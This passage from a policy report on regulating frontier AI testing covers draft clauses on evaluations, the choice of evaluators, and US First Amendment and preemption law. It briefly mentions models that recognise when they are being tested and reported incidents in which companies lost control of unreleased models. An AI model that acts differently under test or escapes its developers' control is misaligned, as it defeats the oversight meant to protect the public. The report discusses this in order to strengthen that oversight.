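> (5) The testers shall have at least 20 working days with the version planned for release, or with one that is not materially different. The developer shall also run shorter tests during training, at points it has notified to the authority in advance.

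The scope clause counts ordinary use by staff as a release, so Anthropic would have needed to test Mythos Preview for about four weeks instead of relying on its 24-hour review. That delay is a real drawback, and a legislature might allow a shorter period for models that score low on the screening tests.

> (6) The developer shall repeat the relevant tests before making any change that a reasonable developer would expect to increase a dangerous capability or weaken a safeguard. Such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer.

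A correction to the model's French grammar would not require a new biology test, but internet access might well require a new cyber test.

> (7) The developer shall report each result with its 95% confidence interval, or explain why it cannot calculate one. If the interval includes a danger threshold in the developer's safety framework, the developer shall treat the model as having reached that threshold.

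Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached a threshold of eight hours. Developers would have a reason to pay for larger and better tests, since an imprecise result would count against them. A threshold set too high would weaken the rule, so the authority may need the power to reject it.

> (8) For ten years, the developer shall keep records that would let a qualified outsider repeat each test, including unsuccessful runs and any sign that the model recognised the test. The developer shall give these records to the authority on request.

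Unsuccessful runs matter because a developer could otherwise keep only the most convenient attempt. The records go to the authority rather than the public because some would help an attacker.

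## Who runs the evaluations and who checks them

The draft evaluation clause in the previous section specifies how hard testers must try, but not who employs them. Legislators have considered five arrangements. The developer can test the model alone or hire an outside evaluator of its choice. The law can require testing by a government-accredited private body. Government evaluators can also do the testing, either from their own institute or from inside the company.

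### Auditing compliance and testing a model

Laws and commentators use "audit", "verification" and "evaluation" loosely to refer to three different jobs. A compliance audit checks whether a company has done what the law and its own safety framework require. An adequacy assessment examines whether the framework is good enough. A model evaluation tests the model itself.

Suppose a framework promises a virology test before release and allows release if the model scores below 50%. The developer tests a version that refuses many of the questions, records a score of 35% and releases the model. A compliance auditor will find that the developer ran the test and respected its threshold. An adequacy assessor should object to the choice of version, but still won't know what the model can do. Only someone who runs the test on a version that doesn't refuse will discover that it scores 70%.

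From 1 January 2028, the Illinois act requires each large developer to retain a third party every year to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section". CSIS lists Illinois as having made third-party evaluation mandatory, but the auditor does not have to test any model. Like California's act, the Illinois act requires only disclosure about outside testing.

An Illinois auditor could still check more than the paperwork. The same section bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has a reason to check whether a company's reassuring claims are true. The act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which should cover raw test records but probably not the model itself. A yearly audit may also come months after a release.

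The original FRONTIER Act would separate the compliance audit from the adequacy assessment. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. The top tier, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge adequacy. Rep. Trahan's office explains in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* that the Great American AI Act draft had given both jobs to the same licensed bodies.

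An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner called verification under that earlier draft "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act defines an assessment more narrowly, as a review of the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. The definition does not require tests of the model, but the regulator must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to demand such tests.

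### The five arrangements compared

| Who evaluates | Example | Access | Who pays | Who sees the results | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | California, New York | Complete | Developer | Developer; the public gets a summary | Nothing leaves the company |
| Outside evaluator chosen by the developer | EU Code of Practice | Same standard as for internal testers | Developer | Developer and AI Office | Confidentiality agreement and security rules |
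| Accredited private body | FRONTIER Act | Company records; the model if the regulator's rules require it | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department | Secure filing and trade-secret rules |
| Government institute | CAISI agreements | What the developer agrees to give | Taxpayers | Developer and government | Terms of the agreement |
| Government staff inside the company | SAFE Act draft | Potentially the same as employees' | Taxpayers, unless Congress sets a fee | Government | Evaluators can work without removing anything |

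### The developer alone

A developer's own staff can start testing during training without sending anything outside the company. California and New York both considered requiring third-party review as well. According to CSIS, the clause in New York's RAISE Act met fierce opposition and was dropped before the bill was signed, while California's legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text. A Michigan bill still contains a third-party duty, but it was not close to passing when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026.

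Even an honest developer has a conflict of interest when it evaluates its own model. The company decides which version to test, when to stop looking for a hidden ability, and how to interpret a score of 48% when the threshold is 50%. It may be able to defend each choice separately, but the same commercial pressure affects all of them. In September 2026, ARI and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups argued that lawmakers and the public have no meaningful way of knowing whether companies keep their own commitments.

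### An outside evaluator chosen by the developer

The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation, but the Code of Practice does. A signatory must run its own tests and also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. Under Appendix 3.5, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, these evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience running model evaluations and proper information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information if they need access to it.

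The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, time and resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's written reasoning, its internal numerical states and the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise, it could learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

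One of the Code's two exceptions covers models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model's assessment could itself have relied on this exception, so in principle a series of slightly improved models could reach the market without an outsider testing any of them.

The other exception applies if the signatory starts looking early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of an outside evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify what pay or conditions the call must offer, so a signatory could qualify after making an unattractive offer. A signatory that relies on either exception must justify doing so to the AI Office.

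The Code is stronger on reporting. The AI Office receives any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality. It also receives an explanation of why the company chose those evaluators and whether their findings influenced its decision. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. They can also tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which makes it harder for a developer to exaggerate that access.

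The Illinois act has more explicit rules about money. It bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result, though an auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells the developer other services could be its auditor. Individual auditors can have conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the developer, as long as the report discloses them.

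Outside evaluators also depend on what the developer's employees tell them, which can be delicate, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, which they deny. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, but said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

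Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. But if employees fear losing their jobs for speaking frankly with an evaluator, the evaluator will learn less, whatever access the contract grants. Whistleblower rules may not help. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's rules as protecting certain employees who disclose violations or specific dangers to the authorities, which do not include private evaluators.

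### Accredited private bodies

Accreditation lets the government decide who is competent to run evaluations without doing the testing itself. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods, including how those methods would keep up with new models. Every element of the plan would need the regulator's approval. The regulator would also set rules on conflicts of interest and require licensed bodies to report their funding sources.

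The organisation would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict. It may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

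The Foundation for American Innovation supports this model because private specialists have greater capacity and competitive incentives. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose their own verifier. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. With only about five developers required to hire verifiers, a verifier that offended one could lose a large part of its market.

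The small number of developers also weakens the case for creating a private verification industry. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently than private verifiers could. Even so, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on private verifiers.

### CAISI's capacity and independence

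CAISI had carried out at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, which shows that a government institute can test models regularly under voluntary agreements. The number gives little indication of how thorough the tests were or whether a bad result would have changed a release.

Governments have resources that private evaluators lack, including classified intelligence, weapons specialists and secure computing facilities. But the Institute for Security and Technology says the US government still needs model access, up-to-date methods and technical talent. It would also have to arrange security clearances and data sharing between agencies. In June OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation with a deadline, after which developers could release their models even if CAISI had not finished. The evaluation would be a formality if CAISI had too few staff to meet that deadline.

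CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is $2 million for each of the five developers with agreements. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director.

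Its independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

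Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while supporters think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if someone did. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

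A statute could reduce the problem by requiring the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period and give the full results to the relevant congressional committees. The statute would also have to fund the centre adequately, because an institute that depends on voluntary access and a small budget has little leverage over the companies it tests.

### Government evaluators inside the company

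The SAFE Act draft proposes stationing evaluators inside a company, where they could watch a model develop, see unsuccessful test runs and question the engineers who built it. They could also examine models that the company uses only internally, which an outside evaluator might never hear about, and the company would not have to send model weights off-site.

American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. They limit how long an inspector stays at one plant, because inspectors may come to identify with the people they work beside. AI companies can also offer a good evaluator a much higher salary. Congress could require evaluators to rotate between companies and to wait before joining one they have inspected. Those rules would protect evaluators' independence but make the jobs harder to fill.

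Embedded evaluators also need a way to report disagreements. Evaluators whose findings go only to a political appointee may know more than any outside evaluator and still have no effect on a model's release. If Congress adopts the SAFE draft, it should make the evaluators' findings part of the record on which the commerce secretary decides whether to block a model.

### Leaks, delay and scarce expertise

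Industry groups have opposed mandatory outside auditors at both the state and federal level. A representative of the trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The June federal draft drew similar complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" and data sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

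Leaks are a serious concern when an evaluator has a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because attackers would want to steal it. Illinois lets a developer require its auditor to work on the premises and bar the auditor from copying material or taking notes. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes may struggle to support a critical finding. Letting the auditor keep notes in a secure room would be a better compromise.

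Illinois may also let developers withhold secrets from state officials. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency agency access to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by those two offices from public-records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to see at least some of them. Officials who see only a redacted report can't judge whether the redactions were justified. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the developer's report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

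Delay is easier to limit, because an outside evaluator can prepare while the model is still in training and then test alongside the developer's staff. Waiting for an evaluator to become available could take longer than the tests.

Expertise is scarce, and Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as Illinois auditors at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Legislators tightened the rules when a state senator complained that an early text would let a next-door neighbour act as auditor. The final act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety, so an accountancy firm could qualify by hiring such specialists.

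The 2028 start date gives firms time to recruit, and Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then. A developer that skips the required audit faces only the act's ordinary penalties, so a very rich company might find it cheaper to pay them than to admit a critical auditor. Industry opposition is not uniform. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory third-party reviews.

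The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to focus outside testing on the most capable models and the most dangerous abilities, but a weaker one for leaving testing entirely to developers, because firms have little incentive to train evaluators until someone has to hire them.

### An illustrative clause on evaluators

The draft below could accompany the earlier clauses on scope and content. It keeps the developer's own evaluation and adds an outside check that the developer doesn't control.

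> (1) Before each release of a covered model, an accredited evaluator shall repeat the tests on which the developer's case for release most depends, and may run others.

The outside evaluator saves scarce time by repeating only the decisive tests. But it is free to run others, so the developer cannot limit it to checking the developer's strongest results.

> (2) The authority shall choose the evaluator. The developer shall pay a fee set by the authority, and the authority shall pay the evaluator.

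This removes the evaluator's incentive to please a customer but not its incentive to please the authority, so Congress or a state would still need to protect the authority's independence.

> (3) The developer must give the evaluator the same access to the model as its own testers have. It may require the evaluator to work on its premises, but may not prevent note-taking or monitor the content of the tests without the evaluator's consent.

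The evaluator can leave the notes in a secure room, so the developer keeps control of its secrets without weakening the report.

> (4) The evaluator shall send its full report to the developer and the authority at the same time. The authority shall publish a summary that omits trade secrets and information useful to an attacker.

Simultaneous delivery prevents the developer from negotiating over the wording before the authority sees it.

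> (5) A developer shall not penalise an employee for giving the evaluator information relevant to the evaluation.

A protection for employees who speak to an assigned evaluator needn't allow them to make secrets public, because the evaluator works under confidentiality rules. It would have given OpenAI's staff a clearer rule about speaking to one.

> (6) If no accredited evaluator is available within 20 working days of the developer's request, the authority shall test the model itself.

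The authority bears the consequences of a shortage of evaluators, which gives it a reason to accredit enough of them. If it has no testing staff of its own, the developer will have to wait during a shortage, so a legislature that adopts this provision should fund that staff from the first day.

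## Constitutional and preemption challenges in the United States

A developer that objects to a testing law can ask a federal court to block it, and the Justice Department has also begun to challenge state AI laws. No American court has yet ruled on a duty to run capability evaluations, but rulings on related laws show which wording would be risky.

### Testing as conduct

The First Amendment restricts laws that limit or compel speech. A duty to test a model looks more like a rule about conduct, such as a requirement to crash-test cars. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court repeated that the amendment does not bar rules on commerce or conduct that burden speech only incidentally. On that view, a law that only requires testing needs little more than a rational purpose to survive a First Amendment challenge.

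A developer would reply that a virology test measures how well a model explains something, so the state is regulating the model because of the content of its answers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, because the ban depended on the content of the advice, but it upheld the ban. The developer's argument is weaker for hacking tests, where the model acts on a computer instead of informing a person. It is also weaker against a testing duty than against a ban, since a test doesn't stop anyone from asking or answering questions. Even if a court accepted the argument, a testing duty would probably survive, because preventing mass deaths is about as strong an interest as a state can have.

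### Reports and publication

The legal outlook is less certain when a developer must describe its results to others. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review for compelled speech. Strict scrutiny, the default, requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Commercial speech gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are not unduly burdensome.

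Keeping a required report confidential helps it survive a First Amendment challenge, but does not exempt it from the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state requirement that online services write reports on the risks their products posed to children. California argued that only the state would see the reports, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions on what was harmful. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was less strict in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), where an investment manager had to file its holdings with the securities regulator. Much of the difference may be because holdings are facts.

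The first AI case on compelled publication concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to extracts from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has mostly used for misleading advertising, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. He also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague, because it follows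 the loose phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics. A law requiring "state-of-the-art" tests would likewise be safer from a vagueness challenge if it listed the dangers to test for.

xAI appealed. Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worried that a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws, and the free-speech organisation behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief in July defending them.

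A Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is a closer guide to how courts would treat required disclosure of test results. The court let California require large companies to publish the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that requirements to report emissions from suppliers and customers, and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably fail strict scrutiny. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court compared the permitted disclosures to product warnings for investors. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the risk reports probably fail because they demand predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is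 preliminary, and a further appeal could change it.

A score on a virology test resembles the emissions figures because it is a fact about the developer's own product. A statement that the model poses an acceptable catastrophic risk resembles the climate-risk report. California's SB 53 requires a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, which falls between the two. The state could argue that the developer only summarises work it has already done under its own framework, and that buyers want to know whether a product is dangerous. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require a company to disclose its existing policies. But the state wrote the definition of catastrophic risk, and how much danger AI poses is fiercely disputed. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings merely because scientists disagreed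 about the risk. No court has ruled on this part of SB 53.

In the climate ruling, the risk-report law failed partly because California could have regulated emissions directly. Applied to AI, that reasoning favours a direct duty to test over a duty to publish opinions about danger. The safest law would require developers to run the tests, send the full record to the regulator, and publish a report of the tests used, the scores and the safeguards. It would also put the publication duty in a separate section and state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes that section down. The climate legislation may lack this protection, since a lower court must now decide whether the valid emissions duties can stand without the invalid one.

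### A ban on release

Publishing a model's weights raises the question of whether computer code is speech. In *Bernstein* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint (a rule that stops speech before it happens), but the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, applying intermediate scrutiny because the ban targeted what the program did.

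Model weights are more like the code in *Corley* than the code in *Bernstein*, because people don't read weights to learn the author's ideas, and the danger comes from running them. Developers have a stronger free-speech claim over the model's answers, which people do read. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but other judges may well disagree.

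Minnesota's law against AI tools that undress people in photographs comes closest to banning a capability. xAI asked for an injunction three days before the law took effect, and the judge refused mainly because of the company's delay and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. Courts have been tougher on laws that target a message. In September a judge stopped Montana from enforcing its deepfake law against a political committee that had altered photographs of candidates (AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*).

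If a court treated release as protected speech, an approval requirement would be the duty most vulnerable to challenge. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly and bore the burden of proof. A drafter can adopt similar safeguards, without conceding that a model is like a film, by setting measurable grounds for refusal, a short deadline for the regulator's decision and an early hearing before a judge. The original FRONTIER Act delays court review of provisional orders but makes an exception for constitutional claims, so a developer seeking quick review would have a strong incentive to raise a First Amendment claim.

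### State rules with national effects

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer normally launches a model everywhere at once, so a month of testing required by New York would in practice delay the launch in Texas.

A state testing requirement would affect AI developers in other states, and before 2023 that alone might have seemed enough to make it unconstitutional. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. California imports almost all its pork, so the ban changed farming in other states. The Supreme Court refused to treat effects outside a state as automatically unlawful. The main question now is whether a law discriminates against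 out-of-state businesses, and a testing requirement that applies equally to every developer does not.

Challengers can still use the older balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* preserved the test in some form, but the farmers lost because some justices saw no substantial burden and others thought judges could not weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs.

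A testing requirement should do well under this standard. The large developers already run such tests, so the extra burden is a few weeks at most, and a state's residents benefit if a model does not help someone start an epidemic. A state ban on releasing a model is harder to defend. A single attorney general could in effect withhold a product from the whole country, and the loss to hospitals and software companies in other states would count as a burden. The state could reply that the developer is free to launch elsewhere and block the state's residents. The strength of that reply depends on whether developers can block users by location, and in June Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

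In *Ross*, the Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law that reached share sales between people with no connection to Illinois. A state should therefore tie its duty to making a model available to people in the state, or to developing or using it there, and never prohibit a release "anywhere". It should also accept an equivalent test carried out for another state. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down Illinois's rule on truck mudguards because Arkansas required a different kind. Conflicting virology test requirements from two states would be less of a problem, since a developer can run both tests, but having to run fifty would be a much greater burden.

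### The executive order and its task force

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the order's policy (quoted in Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It also directed officials to consider withholding some broadband grants from states with such laws and setting a federal disclosure standard through the Federal Communications Commission.

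None of this repeals a state law, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and a president's policy preference is not federal law. The task force can sue a state or join an existing suit, but it has to win on the same grounds as a private company. Agencies can override state law only within the powers Congress gave them. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), an appeals court rejected the Federal Communications Commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the commission had given up its authority over the subject. Grants give the federal government more leverage over states, but officials may attach only conditions that Congress has authorised.

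On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first time the federal government had gone to court against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department claimed that the Act pushed developers to discriminate by race and sex (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026)). That argument may matter little to a testing law, because testing whether a model can write an exploit does not push developers to discriminate. To challenge such a law, the task force would have to rely on arguments about speech and interstate commerce.

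A lawsuit can change how a state regulates AI even without a judgment. After the DOJ intervened in xAI's lawsuit, Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act against xAI until the court had ruled on an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and the legislature replaced the Act within three weeks. The deterrent has been weak elsewhere, and six months after the order, states were regulating AI more than before (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

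### What Congress could override

Congress can preempt state laws, which the order cannot do. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on use or deployment. A state duty to test before release is hard to place in either category, because the testing happens during development but the duty takes effect at deployment. The sponsors evidently read "development" broadly. Roll Call quotes a document from Representative Trahan's office that described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and AB 2013 as preempted.

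Supporters of the freeze could fairly say that a developer should not face a different test in every state, and state attorneys general could still have enforced the federal rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn today's minimum into a maximum. At the current pace, developers would release many generations of models in three years, so the freeze's three-year limit only partly addresses this objection.

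The three main proposals of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. In this they roughly follow a September request from 26 attorneys general of both parties for federal oversight of safety testing that keeps the states' own powers intact (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026)).

A clause preserving state law may not be enough, however. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court held that a federal rule giving carmakers a choice of safety devices blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, although the statute preserved such claims in general terms. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it went the other way and held that federal approval of a drug's label did not prevent a state from demanding a stronger warning. If a federal regulator approves a model and California then forbids its release, a court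 would have to decide whether the approval was permission or only a minimum. Congress can answer in advance:

> Federal approval of a model does not limit a state's power to require further tests or to restrict the model's release in that state. Federal law preempts a state law only if a developer cannot comply with both. Congress consents to such state laws even if they burden interstate commerce.

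The last sentence would remove the *Pike* argument, because Congress may let states impose burdens on interstate commerce that they could not impose without its consent. The Supreme Court requires that consent to be unmistakably clear.

### Leaving the tests to a regulator

The earlier draft clauses on scope and testing let an authority set the screening score and the evaluation standard. Opponents would call this an unlawful transfer of legislative power. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on that ground since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a law that lets an agency set the charges that fund rural telephone and internet services, because Congress had laid down a policy and limits to guide the agency.

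Disputes over what a statute covers are the more practical danger. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress required "appropriate evaluations" and the regulator decided that this included tests for mass manipulation, a court would decide for itself whether the phrase covered them. *West Virginia v. EPA* also requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of major importance, which would very likely include blocking a leading AI model.

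*Loper Bright* also leaves Congress a way round the difficulty, because a statute can expressly give an agency discretion, and courts then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A safer clause would name the power and fence it in:

> The authority may set and revise the compute threshold, the screening tests and the evaluation standard. It shall set them at the level needed to identify models that could materially help cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, taking account of the published evidence and the cost of testing. It may prohibit the release of a model that fails to meet the standard.

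The figures give a court a standard for judging the regulator's actions. The final sentence is explicit because a power to block should not depend on inference. The figures also limit flexibility, since a regulator that discovered a new kind of danger below them would have to go back to Congress.

In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role because the company only made recommendations and the agency decided. A licensed verifier may therefore test a model and recommend against release, but the regulator should decide whether to block it. The regulator should seek large fines in court, because *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that defendants have a right to a jury when an agency seeks civil penalties for fraud, and developers would try to extend that right to penalties for false test reports.

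These federal limits on delegation do not bind state legislatures. State constitutions set their own limits, and New York's can be strict. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking ban because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. If the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services ordered developers to run particular tests without an amendment to the RAISE Act, challengers would probably cite that case.
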